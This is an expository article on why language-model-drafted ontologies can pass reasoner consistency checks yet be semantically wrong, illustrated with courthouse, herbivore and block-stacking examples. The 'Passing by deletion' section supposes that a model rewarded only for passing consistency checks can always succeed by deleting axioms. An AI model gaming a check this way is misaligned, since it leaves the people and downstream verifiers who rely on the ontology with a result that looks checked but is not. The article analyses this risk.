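# Logical consistency and semantic correctness in ontologies drafted by language models

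## Ontologies, reasoners and machine drafting

In computer science, an ontology is a vocabulary of classes and relations together with logical axioms, which are formal statements that are taken as true and limit what the vocabulary can mean. Researchers were already building ontologies for medicine, law, mechanical engineering and electronic commerce in the 1990s (Guarino, 1998, *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*). Programs called reasoners check the axioms for contradictions and derive what follows from them. Language models can now write the axioms, and in a common arrangement the model drafts them and a reasoner checks them. Other software may then rely on the resulting ontology, possibly including a safety verifier, which checks a proof that an AI system meets its specification.

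An ontology can pass a reasoner's consistency check and still contain false statements. *What is an Ontology?* (2018) gives the example of a class formally named P and labelled "Dog", and a class formally named R and labelled "German Shepherd". An axiom makes P and R disjoint, so nothing can belong to both. The axiom is logically acceptable, since many classes do not overlap, but the labels make it false because German Shepherds are dogs. A reasoner cannot detect this error because it uses the formal names and ignores the labels.

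### A small ontology

The ontology below is about a courthouse. Its judges and students come from an example that *Ontology Revision based on Pre-trained Language Models* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses to explain logical conflicts.

| Axiom | In English |
|---|---|
| Judge ⊑ Person | Every judge is a person. |
| Judge ⊑ ¬Student | No judge is a student. |
| Judge ⊑ ∃presidesOver.Trial | Every judge presides over at least one trial. |
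| Judge(ana) | Ana is a judge. |
| Student(krissy) | Krissy is a student. |

Judge, Person, Student and Trial are classes, which stand for collections of things. The relation presidesOver stands for a collection of pairs. The names ana and krissy stand for individuals. The symbol ⊑ means that everything in the class on its left is also in the class on its right. Logicians call this subsumption and say that Person subsumes Judge. The expression ∃presidesOver.Trial combines presidesOver and Trial into a new class, which contains all the things that preside over some trial.

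This notation belongs to description logic, a family of logics that underlies OWL, the standard Web Ontology Language. *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* (Lima, Costa and Moreno, 2019) describes the version behind OWL 2. This version restricts the form of axioms so that every reasoning task is guaranteed to finish in finite time.

The axioms about judges in general hold whoever the judges are. Logicians put such axioms about classes in a "TBox" (for terminology) and facts about individuals, such as the lines about Ana and Krissy, in an "ABox" (for assertions). Guarino would reserve the word ontology for statements that are true in any state of affairs because of what their words mean, and would put Ana's job in a surrounding knowledge base. Lima and colleagues use the word for both parts together, which suits a discussion of reasoners because they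 check both parts at once.

The reasoner treats the word "Judge" in the table as a symbol that could be replaced with C17, but a person reads it as an English word that carries a lot of meaning. Many OWL files separate the symbol from the word by giving the class an opaque identifier and putting the human-readable name in an annotation called rdfs:label, often with a longer comment beside it. Removing every label and comment does not change what the reasoner derives.

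People still rely on labels, which specify meaning less precisely than they seem to. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025) points out that two people may accept the same formal axioms and still understand the ontology differently because they interpret its natural-language descriptions differently. The rdfs:label annotation also doesn't indicate whether a name was chosen as a memory aid or is meant to identify the meaning precisely.

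### Models, consistency and entailment

An interpretation starts with a domain, which can be any non-empty set. It then assigns a member of the domain to each individual name, a subset of the domain to each class, and a set of ordered pairs of members to each relation.

For the courthouse, take a domain of three things: 1, 2 and 3. Let ana name 1 and krissy name 2. Let Judge and Person both be the set {1}, let Student be {2} and Trial {3}, and let presidesOver contain only the pair (1, 3). Now check the axioms. Everything in Judge is in Person. Nothing in Judge is in Student. The only judge, 1, presides over 3, which is a trial. Ana is in Judge and Krissy is in Student. Every axiom comes out true, which makes this interpretation a logical model of the ontology. (The phrase has nothing to do with language models.)

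An ontology is consistent if it has at least one logical model, so the three-element model above proves that the courthouse ontology is consistent. The proof doesn't require checking the ontology against real judges or courts.

Entailment is a stricter condition. The axioms entail a statement if it is true in every one of their logical models. They entail that Ana is a person, because in every model she is in Judge and all of Judge is in Person. They do not entail that Krissy is a person, though most readers will have assumed that she is. In the model above, she is the thing 2 and Person contains only 1, and one such model is enough to rule out the entailment. Similarly, the axioms of the textbook film ontology that Lima and colleagues work through make every director a person but leave open whether actors are.

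Reasoners can check entailment by testing consistency. To find out whether the axioms entail that Ana is a person, a reasoner can add the statement that Ana is not a person and test whether the enlarged ontology is consistent. Here it finds a contradiction, so the entailment holds. Subsumption can be tested the same way. To check whether every student must be a person, the reasoner supposes that some student is not a person. No contradiction follows, so the axioms don't settle whether every student is a person. Some reasoners try to construct a model and, if they fail, show that none exists. Others manipulate the axioms as strings of symbols until they derive a contradiction or reach a point where none can arise.

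The courthouse axioms also entail that Ana and Krissy are different individuals. This has to be proved because two names in description logic can refer to the same individual, as "kubrick" and "stanley" do in the film ontology. The proof uses the axiom that no judge is a student.

### A consistent ontology with an impossible class

Suppose someone adds a class called StudentJudge and two axioms: every student judge is a student, and every student judge is a judge. Since no judge is a student, nothing can be a student judge. The ontology is still consistent, because the three-element model satisfies both axioms if StudentJudge is the empty set. Both are trivially true when there are no student judges.

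However, the ontology is no longer coherent. An ontology is coherent if each named class has a member in at least one logical model. A class that is empty in every model is unsatisfiable, and by the definition Ji and colleagues adopt, one unsatisfiable class makes the whole ontology incoherent.

Adding the fact that Jackie is a student judge makes the ontology inconsistent. Jackie would have to belong to a class that must be empty in every model, so the ontology has no models. An ontology entails a statement if the statement is true in every model. When there are no models, this condition holds vacuously for every statement, so the ontology now entails both that Krissy is a trial and that she is not.

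An unsatisfiable class can therefore go unnoticed in a consistent ontology until somebody records a member of it. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (Lambrix, 2019) cites an analysis that found 144 unsatisfiable classes in TAMBIS, a bioinformatics ontology. The number of separate mistakes may be smaller, since one unsatisfiable class can make every class whose definition depends on it unsatisfiable too. Reasoners routinely test for unsatisfiable classes, so "the reasoner found nothing wrong" usually means that the ontology is both consistent and coherent.

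### The open-world assumption

If a table of judges and trials has no row for Krissy, most databases will answer no to the query of whether Krissy presides over a trial. These databases make the closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from the records is false. Description logic makes the open-world assumption, under which anything the axioms do not settle is unknown. Krissy presides over a trial in some models of the courthouse but not in others, so the reasoner can derive neither answer.

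Ana's case may surprise anyone used to databases even more. Every judge presides over at least one trial, and Ana is a judge, but the ontology lists no trials. A database with such a rule would reject her record as incomplete. The reasoner instead infers that Ana presides over some trial, without needing a name for it.

A reasoner also draws inferences from axioms that look like input checks. If an ontology states that anything that presides over something is a judge, and a clerk mistakenly enters that a particular gavel presides over trial 9, the reasoner accepts the entry and infers that the gavel is a judge, and hence a person. It finds no contradiction unless other axioms identify the thing as a gavel and state that no gavel is a person.

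Leaving something out therefore never makes a consistent ontology inconsistent, because removing axioms cannot rule out any models. Omissions can still reduce what a search finds. Lambrix reports that a query on PubMed, a medical literature database, would lose 55% of its results if the ontology lacked the statement that scleritis is a scleral disease. An author who wants a closed list has to add an axiom saying so, for instance that Ana is the only judge.

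### How machine drafting works

Writing axioms by hand is slow and requires people who know both the subject and the logic. The usual remedy is a loop in which a language model writes a draft, programs check it, and the model revises it using the error messages. Systems differ in how much of this they automate, and many run the checks separately or only at the end. *From GPT to Mistral*, by Fathallah, Das and colleagues, describes NeOn-GPT, a system that runs the whole loop and whose stages are a convenient guide to the process.

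The process starts from requirements or from source text. NeOn-GPT takes a 120 to 150 word description of the domain, 10 to 15 keywords and a few worked examples. From these the language model writes the ontology's purpose and scope, then a set of competency questions, which the ontology must answer correctly. For the courthouse, one might be "Which judge presides over this trial?" NeOn-GPT uses these questions to guide the draft, but its later automatic checks do not test whether the finished ontology answers them.

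The model next extracts classes and relations from the questions, arranges the classes in a hierarchy and writes the result in Turtle, a compact text format that can hold OWL. At this point people can supply fragments of existing ontologies for it to reuse. In response to further prompts, the model adds more axioms (for example, that hasPart is the inverse of isPartOf), then individuals, and finally the English comments on classes and relations that people will use to understand the axioms.

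A parser then reads the file and checks only its grammar. If a full stop is missing after a statement, the parser stops and reports the line number and the cause. But it would accept the courthouse draft even if the draft mistakenly contained the axiom Trial ⊑ Judge, which means that every trial is a judge.

After parsing, the ontology goes to two reasoners, HermiT and Pellet. They would flag StudentJudge as unsatisfiable, and a companion tool would list the axioms responsible. They would not flag Trial ⊑ Judge, because every axiom can still be true while every class in the original courthouse example has a member. This happens if Ana is the only judge and the only trial, and she presides over herself. A person reading the derived hierarchy would notice that trials now count as persons, but the result "consistent and coherent" would not reveal this. The errors a reasoner can catch depend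 on what other axioms the drafter included. If the draft also contained the axiom that no trial is a person, the same slip would make the ontology inconsistent, because there could be no trials and therefore no judges, yet Ana is a judge.

NeOn-GPT also scans for common modelling mistakes with OOPS!, the Ontology Pitfall Scanner. The tool searches for known patterns, such as circular subclass chains, missing disjointness axioms, or a custom relation called "is" used in place of OWL's own subclass relation. This catches some poor modelling that is logically harmless. The scan cannot distinguish the incorrect Trial ⊑ Judge from the correct Judge ⊑ Person, because the two have the same form and telling which is wrong requires knowing what the words mean.

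When a check fails, the system sends the error message and the relevant part of the ontology back to the language model. The model proposes an addition, deletion or replacement, the system applies the patch, and the check runs again, up to 25 times for each kind of check. A last pass repeats all the checks, in case a repair at one stage has broken something at another. In the pitfall scan, NeOn-GPT tries to repair only the faults that OOPS! rates as critical, because Fathallah and colleagues had found that models often struggle with the rest.

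The repair needs to be checked as carefully as the draft. The reasoner's explanation for StudentJudge consists of three axioms: no judge is a student, every student judge is a student, and every student judge is a judge. Deleting any one of them restores coherence. If the model deletes the axiom that no judge is a student, the ontology allows judges to enrol for a degree, which may be what the court wanted. If it deletes the axiom that every student judge is a student, the ontology keeps a class named StudentJudge whose members, being judges, cannot be students. The reasoner accepts both versions. Lambrix warns that repair systems that use logic alone may well choose a solution that is wrong about the domain, and therefore wants a domain expert involved in both finding and repairing defects.

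## What a consistency check establishes

The reasoner accepts both repairs of StudentJudge because each has an interpretation that satisfies it. A short argument about renaming proves that the result depends only on the pattern the axioms form, not on the English words in them.

### The renaming argument

We can replace each name in any ontology with a meaningless code, using the same code wherever a name occurs and a different code for each name. The logical symbols ⊑, ¬ and ∃ keep their meanings. In the courthouse ontology, Judge ⊑ Person becomes C1 ⊑ C2, Judge ⊑ ¬Student becomes C1 ⊑ ¬C3, and Judge ⊑ ∃presidesOver.Trial becomes C1 ⊑ ∃R1.C4.

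Any interpretation that makes all the original axioms true can be turned into an interpretation of the coded ontology. The domain stays the same, and each code stands for exactly what the old name stood for, so C1 gets the set that belonged to Judge, R1 gets the pairs that belonged to presidesOver, and so on. The truth of an axiom depends only on which things, sets and pairs its symbols stand for, so every coded axiom is true as well. Each logical model of the original ontology therefore gives a model of the coded one, and reversing the replacement gives the converse.

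The coded ontology therefore has a model exactly when the original has one, so either both are consistent or neither is. A class can have a member exactly when its coded version can, so the same is true of coherence. The original axioms entail a statement exactly when the coded axioms entail its coded version. A correct reasoner therefore has to give the same answers for both, even though the coded file contains no English.

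The replacement has to be one-for-one because reasoners use names only to tell whether two occurrences are the same symbol. If Judge and Student both became C1, the axiom that no judge is a student would become C1 ⊑ ¬C1. Only an empty class satisfies that axiom, and Ana belongs to C1, so the ontology would become inconsistent.

The codes can be English words. Swapping Person and Student throughout the courthouse ontology makes the axioms mean that every judge is a student, that no judge is a person, and that Krissy is a person. The result is absurd but exactly as consistent as the original. Other words turn the ontology into a set of true statements about geometry: every triangle is a polygon, no triangle is a circle, and every triangle has at least one line segment as a side. Ana becomes a particular triangle and Krissy a particular circle.

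A failed consistency check is more informative than a passed one. An ontology that fails has no models, so no interpretation of its names makes all the axioms true, including the intended one. At least one axiom must therefore be wrong about the subject. A pass shows only that some interpretation makes all the axioms true, and that interpretation may have nothing to do with the subject.

### Hilbert and Frege

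Mathematicians debated what a consistency proof establishes long before automated reasoners existed. In 1899 David Hilbert proved that the axioms of Euclidean geometry are consistent if the theory of the real numbers is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007) explains that he interpreted "point" as a pair of real numbers, "line" as a ratio of real numbers and "lies on" as an algebraic relation between them. This turned the axioms into theorems about real numbers, so a contradiction in the geometry would also be a contradiction in the arithmetic. In a letter that December, Hilbert wrote that the axioms would hold just as well of "love, law, chimney-sweep" if these things stood in the right relations.

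The letter's recipient, the logician Gottlob Frege, rejected the method. Frege held that the axioms of geometry express thoughts about points and lines. Reading them as statements about numbers produces, on his view, different thoughts, whose consistency does not establish the consistency of the original ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with two sentences, "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". They are consistent in Hilbert's sense. Let "Jones" name the number 7, let the things that had a nightmare be the prime numbers, and let the things that had a dream be the numbers greater than 12. Both sentences are then true, because 7 is prime and is not greater than 12. But a nightmare is a kind of dream, so the sentences can't both be true with their ordinary English meanings.

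A reasoner would pass these two sentences too. It would find the contradiction only if someone added the axiom HadNightmare ⊑ HadDream, meaning that everyone who had a nightmare had a dream. Every reading then fails, including the number reading, in which 7 is in the first class but not the second. Frege would have reached the same result by analysing the concept of a nightmare and then proving the contradiction. A reasoner can do only the proof, so whoever drafts the axioms has to do the analysis. If the drafter leaves out a link between concepts, the reasoner may miss a contradiction.

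Reasoners test for consistency in Hilbert's sense. People who hear that an ontology is consistent may assume something closer to Frege's.

### McDermott's wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed renaming program components as a test of whether AI researchers were fooling themselves. Programs of the time had components with names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in a blog post that shares the title of McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes these as names for what the programmer would like the program to do rather than for what it does. McDermott wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and should instead call it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding (quoted in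 Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge, which is similar to an ontology. Some programs represented the idea that happiness is a state of mind as an "IS-A" link between nodes called HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, quotes McDermott's suggestion of renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073. This gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". The essay then replaces the other two names and points out that nobody could tell whether G1071(G1072, G1073) was about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

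As Paine notes, McDermott also counted "is a" among the wishful names and spent three pages on its misuse. Description logic has dealt with this part of the problem by giving the symbol ⊑ an exact definition, which a reasoner applies in the same way whatever the classes are. McDermott's 1976 criticism still applies to the class names.

McDermott's test, which concerns people's confidence, can be used on a machine-drafted ontology together with the renaming argument, which is about a program's verdict. Once a draft has passed its checks, a reviewer could read a version with codes in place of names and ask how much of it still looks right. Any confidence the reviewer loses came from the words, which the reasoner has not checked.

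Language models, unlike reasoners, rely on the words. Mai, Chu and Paulheim (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?*, measured how much by replacing terms in a dictionary with gibberish ("macaron" became "twiglomptoroa") while keeping the relations between them. They gave models two concepts with their definitions and asked whether one was a subclass of the other. On a set of 244 concepts related to sweets, GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.945 with English words to 0.566 with gibberish. Training a smaller model on gibberish examples raised its score, but never as high as training it on English did.

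Those models are now old, and later results are more mixed. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports that renaming the symbols in the rules of 35 games lowered performance only mildly. Dictionary words with unrelated meanings did more harm than random strings. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a larger effect when QwQ-32B attempted a block-stacking puzzle with renamed actions. Accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.47 depending on the new names, and was lowest when they suggested reversible operations, such as planting and harvesting, or formed a coherent story about something else, such as legal proceedings.

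The words in an ontology can therefore mislead the language model that drafts it without affecting the reasoner's check. The risk is greatest where a field gives an everyday word a special meaning, a case that Mai and colleagues also raise. In court, a "party" is someone on one side of a case. If a model wrote axioms for a party in the sense of a social gathering, the reasoner could not detect the error.

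### Passing by deletion

An ontology can also pass because it contains very little, since removing axioms never rules out a model. A file with no axioms is true in every interpretation, so it is consistent. It is also coherent, because any class in it could have a member. A draft with only a long list of class names and careful English comments would pass both tests for the same reason.

Some much fuller drafts cannot fail the consistency check either. Consider an interpretation with only one thing in its domain. Every individual name refers to that thing, every class contains it, and every relation links it to itself. Any axiom of the form "every A is a B", "every A is related to some B" or "every A is related only to Bs" is then true. This interpretation violates only one axiom in the courthouse example, that no judge is a student. Without that axiom, the courthouse would pass the check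 no matter how many false axioms of these forms someone added, including "every trial is a judge" and "every person is a trial".

A consistency check can fail only if the ontology contains something that the one-thing interpretation violates, such as a disjointness axiom, another negative statement, a statement that two names refer to different things, or a requirement that there be at least two of something. Many ontologies may contain few such statements. *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* (2024) cites research on 1,275 ontologies, of which only 97 contained disjointness axioms. The paper suggests that experts omit these axioms because they seem too obvious to state. Some of the other 1,178 ontologies may use negation in another form, but an ontology with no negative statements may be guaranteed to pass.

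Adding axioms never removes an entailment, a property that logicians call monotonicity, so adding axioms can't make an inconsistent ontology consistent. Every successful repair has to delete or weaken at least one of the axioms behind the contradiction. Deleting enough axioms always works, because the ontology has finitely many and an empty ontology is consistent. If a repair loop rewards a language model only for passing the consistency check, the model can therefore always succeed by deleting axioms.

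In the courthouse ontology, deleting the axiom that no judge is a student would resolve the contradiction about Jackie, but it would also remove the proof that Ana and Krissy are different people. That axiom is the only negative one in the ontology. Without it, the one-thing interpretation would satisfy all the remaining axioms, and the reasoner could no longer catch any mistake that takes one of the positive forms. Whether drafting systems actually delete axioms this way is an empirical question, which a record of deleted axioms would help answer but a passed consistency check would not.

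People are also tempted to leave out constraints that could produce errors. The tutorial for a well-known teaching ontology about pizza advises beginners against declaring what kinds of thing a relation can connect. In *The African Wildlife Ontology tutorial ontologies*, Keet (2019) objects that an ontology with fewer constraints is worse because it "admits more unintended models", meaning models that do not match what its author means. Keet grants that the advice might make sense if the aim is to spare novices error messages from the reasoner.

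Deleting axioms also changes the answers to questions about what is possible. *Competency Questions and SPARQL-OWL Queries Dataset and Analysis* (2018) discusses whether there are carnivores that still eat some plants or parts of plants. This question can be about whether the ontology records any such animal or whether its axioms allow one. In the second case, the answer depends on whether the axioms make carnivores disjoint from things that eat plants. If the disjointness axioms have been removed, the answer may be yes only because no remaining axiom could rule such an animal out.

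### The herbivore and the leaf

*VSPO* (Choi, Hwang and Lee, 2025), a paper about generating test questions for ontologies, gives an example of an error that reasoners typically miss. The example modifies a definition from the African Wildlife Ontology, Keet's teaching ontology. The English annotation describes herbivores as "exactly those animals that eat only plants or parts of plants", but the modified axiom has "and" instead of "or".

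The expression ∀eats.Plant means the class of things that eat only plants. The symbol ⊓ means "and", ⊔ means "or", and ≡ means that two classes have the same members. The table compares the modified axiom with two ways of using "or".

| Version | Axiom | What a herbivore may eat |
|---|---|---|
| "And" | Herbivore ≡ ∀eats.Plant ⊓ ∀eats.(∃isPartOf.Plant) | Only things that are both plants and parts of plants |
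| "Or" for each item | Herbivore ≡ ∀eats.(Plant ⊔ ∃isPartOf.Plant) | Plants and parts of plants, in any mixture |
| "Or" between diets | Herbivore ≡ ∀eats.Plant ⊔ ∀eats.(∃isPartOf.Plant) | Either nothing but plants or nothing but parts of plants |

The "and" version is so strict because each "only" applies to everything the animal eats, so every item has to meet both conditions. The natural reading of the annotation is "or" for each item. Replacing ⊓ with ⊔ in the modified axiom puts the "or" between whole diets instead, which excludes a goat that eats a leaf and then a whole seedling. This mistake is easy to make, and one of the reference questions that Choi and colleagues use for this error also has the "or" between two whole diets. Each of the three axioms passes a consistency check on its own because the one-thing interpretation satisfies all of them.

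Now add a giraffe called Gina. All giraffes are herbivores, Gina is a giraffe, Gina eats a particular leaf, and the leaf is part of some plant. Under the "and" version, the reasoner can argue as follows:

1. Gina is a giraffe, so Gina is a herbivore.
2. Herbivores eat only plants.
3. Gina eats the leaf, so the leaf is a plant.

The reasoner adds this conclusion to its existing facts and reports no problem. The ontology is consistent because it has a model in which a giraffe eats a leaf, the leaf is part of a tree, and both the leaf and the tree count as plants. With "or" applied to each item, the reasoner can conclude only that the leaf is a plant or part of a plant, which was already established.

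The false conclusion can cause further errors. A search for all the plants in the ontology would return the leaf. If the ontology also contained an axiom that every plant has a root, the reasoner would infer that the leaf has a root.

Changing "and" to "or" does not repair another mismatch in the example. "Eats only plants" is true of anything that eats nothing, and the modified axiom leaves out the annotation's word "animals". A stone that eats nothing therefore counts as a herbivore under all three versions. If the ontology also contained the axiom that every herbivore is an animal, the reasoner would infer that the stone is an animal. Adding Animal as a condition in the definition would prevent this.

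Adding the axiom Plant ⊑ ¬∃isPartOf.Plant ("no plant is part of a plant") makes plants and plant parts disjoint. Under the "and" version, the leaf has to be a plant because Gina eats it, but it is also part of a plant. The axiom forbids this, so the ontology has no models and the reasoner reports an inconsistency. Under "or" for each item, the ontology is still consistent, because the model with the giraffe, the leaf and the tree works if the tree is the only plant.

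Choi and colleagues write that logical inference alone cannot identify errors of this type. Gina's leaf suggests the narrower claim that a reasoner misses such an error until the definition conflicts with something else in the ontology. Here the conflict required both the disjointness axiom and a record of a herbivore eating something. Without that record, the "and" version is consistent even with the disjointness axiom, and the class Herbivore can still have members, as long as they eat nothing. Adding the axiom that every giraffe eats some leaf would make Giraffe unsatisfiable, and the reasoner would flag the problem before anyone had entered any animals.

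### What richer axioms can catch

More axioms give a reasoner more chances to find a conflict, but it cannot identify which of the conflicting axioms is wrong. Five statements are enough to produce the contradiction about Gina: the "and" definition, the disjointness axiom, and the statements that giraffes are herbivores, that Gina is a giraffe and that Gina eats the leaf. As with StudentJudge, deleting any one of them removes the contradiction, and a language model that deleted the disjointness axiom would keep the faulty definition.

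The new axiom may also be wrong. Keet gives the example of adding an axiom that only animals eat things to the African Wildlife Ontology, which includes carnivorous plants. This makes the class CarnivorousPlant unsatisfiable, although nothing is wrong with the class. The fault is in the axiom, which overlooks plants such as the Venus flytrap. The disjointness of plants and plant parts is also open to question. A cutting grafted onto a tree becomes part of the tree, and whether it is still a plant in its own right depends on how the ontology's developers use the word "plant".

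Even correct additions expose only the errors they conflict with. Suppose the definition puts "or" between two diets, so that a herbivore eats either only plants or only parts of plants. Gina and the disjointness axiom don't contradict this definition, because Gina's recorded diet is one plant part. The check finds the error only when the ontology also records a herbivore with a mixed diet, such as the goat. The goat eats a leaf, which is not a plant, and a seedling, which is not part of a plant, so it fits neither diet.

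A consistency check can keep missing an error if the same drafter writes every added axiom. By the renaming argument, a draft that uses "herbivore" for meat-eaters and "carnivore" for plant-eaters throughout is consistent exactly when the correctly worded version is, and this remains true however many axioms the drafter adds with the two words still swapped. An axiom from someone who uses the words properly could expose the mistake. If a zookeeper entered a lion as a carnivore that eats impalas, the draft's definition would make impalas plants or parts of plants, which would contradict an axiom that no animal is either. A language model that writes the definitions, the disjointness axioms and the example facts may carry the same misunderstanding into all three.

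## Semantic correctness and intended meaning

The swapped words show up in the lion's record because the zookeeper uses "carnivore" correctly and the draft does not. Judging which use is correct requires a standard outside the axioms, which ontology researchers call the intended meaning of the vocabulary. Guarino defined this standard mathematically in 1998 so that researchers could compare it with what a set of axioms allows.

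### Intended models

An older textbook definition, by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson, treats a conceptualization as a set of things together with the relations that hold among them. Suppose there are two blocks, a and b, and a rests on b. The relation "on" is then the set containing the single pair (a, b). If somebody moves a beside b, the set becomes empty. By this definition the conceptualization has changed, although the meaning of "on" has not. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* raises the same objection, that the definition equates a concept with the things it refers to in one state of the world.

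Guarino treats the meaning of "on" as a rule that gives the right pairs of blocks for every possible arrangement.

| Term | Formula | For two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Domain space | ⟨D, W⟩ | D contains the blocks a and b. W contains three possible worlds: the blocks are apart, a is on b, or b is on a. |
| Conceptual relation | ρ: W → 2^(Dⁿ) | "On" gives no pairs in the first world, (a, b) in the second and (b, a) in the third. |
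| Conceptualization | C = ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩ | The blocks, the three worlds, and a set ℜ of conceptual relations that contains only "on". |
| Ontological commitment | K = ⟨C, ℑ⟩ | ℑ links the symbol "on" to the conceptual relation in ℜ, and links any names to blocks. |

In the second row, n is the number of things the relation connects, which is two for "on". Dⁿ is the set of all ordered lists of n things, and 2^(Dⁿ) is the set of all collections of such lists. The rule ρ assigns one collection to each world.

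A logical model is intended if, for some world in W, it interprets every symbol exactly as the ontological commitment does in that world. The two-block example has three worlds and therefore three intended models.

All the symbols have to take their values from the same world, a point Guarino corrected after the paper's first publication. Suppose the vocabulary also had a class Clear, for blocks with nothing on them. If each symbol could use a different world, a model could combine the value of "on" from the world where a is on b with the value of Clear from the world where the blocks are apart. Block b would then count as clear even though a is on it.

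Guarino defines an ontology as a set of axioms designed so that its models approximate the intended ones. The match is usually inexact because the right axioms are hard to find and not always convenient to use. The account of meaning is also approximate. "Triangle" and "trilateral" apply to the same figures in every possible world, so the account gives them the same meaning, although one word is about angles and the other about sides. Guarino accepts this as a known drawback.

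Intended models depend on how people think of a subject, and people can be wrong about it. If a zoologist believed that whales were fish, an ontology could match the zoologist's intended models and still be false. *What is an Ontology?* proves that a correct ontology of a conceptualization is also correct about the domain if the conceptualization is correct.

### Precision and correctness

Two blocks form four ordered pairs: (a, a), (a, b), (b, a) and (b, b). An interpretation of "on" can include or leave out each pair, which makes 2⁴ = 16 interpretations. Only three are intended. The others include one in which both blocks are on themselves and one in which each block is on the other.

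Adding the axiom on(x, y) → ¬on(y, x) prevents two blocks from each being on the other. It also prevents a block from being on itself, because x and y can be the same block. The only interpretations that satisfy the axiom are the three intended models, in which neither block is on the other, only a is on b, or only b is on a.

Guarino (2021), in *Computational Ontologies and their Logical Models*, a set of lecture slides, compares the admitted models with the intended ones in a diagram labelled "Precision and Correctness". The formulas appear in an essay that Guarino contributed to *Why Evaluate Ontology Technologies?* (2004), a collection with pieces by Gómez-Pérez and others. That essay uses the name "coverage" for correctness. If I is the set of intended models and O is the set of models that the ontology admits, then:

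- Correctness = |I ∩ O| / |I|, the share of intended models that the axioms admit.
- Precision = |I ∩ O| / |O|, the share of admitted models that are intended.

The table applies both formulas to different axioms about the two blocks.

| Axioms | Models admitted | Intended models among them | Precision | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 3 | 3/16 | 1 |
| No block is on itself | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1 |
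| "On" never holds both ways | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "On" never holds both ways, and some block is on another | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| "On" always holds both ways | 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| Every block is on itself | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six ontologies are consistent, including the last, which admits four models and gets every one of them wrong.

Axioms that are too weak admit unintended models, which lowers precision, as in the first two rows. Axioms that are too strong exclude intended models, which lowers correctness. The fourth ontology has this fault because it rules out the world in which the blocks are apart. An ontology can have both faults, as the last two do.

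If correctness is 1, every axiom is true in every intended model, and so is everything the axioms entail. The reasoner may fail to derive something true, but it will not derive anything false. Axioms that are too weak can still mislead someone who asks what is possible, because the ontology allows situations it should exclude. If correctness is below 1, at least one axiom is false in some intended model, and the reasoner may draw false conclusions from it.

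The courthouse example contains both faults. Its axioms are too weak because they leave open whether Krissy is a person. Adding Trial ⊑ Judge ("every trial is a judge") makes them much too strong. Ana has to preside over at least one trial, so every model contains a trial, and the new axiom makes that trial a judge. No intended model satisfies the extended axioms, so correctness is 0, even though the ontology passes the reasoner's consistency and coherence checks.

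The herbivore definition with "and" is also too strong, because it excludes the ordinary case of a giraffe eating a leaf that is not itself a plant.

In the 2004 essay, Guarino treats high correctness as more important than high precision, since users who already know what the terms mean can often tolerate low precision. Low precision causes problems when users don't share that understanding. The 2021 slides describe two software agents that both use the word "service", one to mean an action and the other a commitment to act. Their intended models have nothing in common, but if both ontologies are imprecise, some models satisfy both sets of axioms. The agents then appear to agree when they don't, which Guarino calls "false agreement". Adding a few axioms to each ontology can remove the overlap. Guarino therefore warns against relying on "lightweight" ontologies such as schema.org, whose developers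 leave terms loosely specified so that more people can reuse them.

### A vocabulary too poor to draw the distinction

An ontology can have perfect precision and correctness and still fail to separate a real example from a counterexample. The slides call the missing quality accuracy and illustrate it with three blocks, one relation "on", and two axioms. The first axiom is that if x is on y, then y is not on x. The second is equivalent to (on(x, z) ∧ on(z, y)) → ¬on(x, y), which means that if x is on y, no third block is between them. Guarino describes this ontology as precise but not accurate.

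The two axioms are not quite precise. Three blocks form nine ordered pairs, so "on" has 2⁹ = 512 interpretations. The first axiom leaves 27. The second removes the 6 in which a block is on another block and also on the block beneath that one, leaving 21. In 2 of the 21, the blocks form a circle, with a on b, b on c and c on a, which ordinary stacked blocks cannot do. If the other 19 are the intended models, precision is 19/21, and a further axiom against circles would raise it to 1.

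Even then, accuracy would remain a problem. Suppose that a hangs from a string just above b without touching it, and someone mistakenly records that a is on b. The logical model for this case contains only the pair (a, b), as does the model for a case in which a really is resting on b. The two models are identical, so no axiom about "on" alone can be true in one and false in the other.

The slides give two reasons for such failures. One is a lack of primitives, meaning that the ontology is missing a relation. If it had a relation "touches" and an axiom that a block touches whatever it is on, the record of the hanging block would contradict the ontology, as long as someone had also recorded that the blocks were not touching. The other is a lack of entities. In the 1998 paper, Guarino suggests adding the blocks' locations to the domain, so that these determine whether one block is on another.

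Guarino argues that if the vocabulary were rich enough for each model to describe its world completely, the intended models would be enough to reconstruct the conceptualization. Axioms that admitted exactly those models would make a "perfect" ontology. But a more detailed ontology is harder to develop and slower to reason with. Guarino therefore distinguishes detailed ontologies, which people consult for reference, from coarse ones that software can use while it runs.

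The courthouse ontology has a similar gap because it contains no dates. "Every judge presides over at least one trial" could refer to trials now in progress or to a judge's whole career. The ontology cannot distinguish a judge who is sitting today from one who last heard a case ten years ago, and adding more axioms with the same terms would not help.

### "On" or "under"

The ontology with two blocks and one axiom scores 1 on both precision and correctness. It would have the same scores even if its author had meant "under".

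When a is on b, the relation "on" contains (a, b) and "under" contains (b, a). When b is on a, the pairs are swapped, and when the blocks are apart, both relations are empty. Across the three worlds, each relation produces the same three sets: no pairs, only (a, b), and only (b, a), so "on" and "under" have the same intended models. "Is heavier than" would also have these models if the blocks could also weigh the same.

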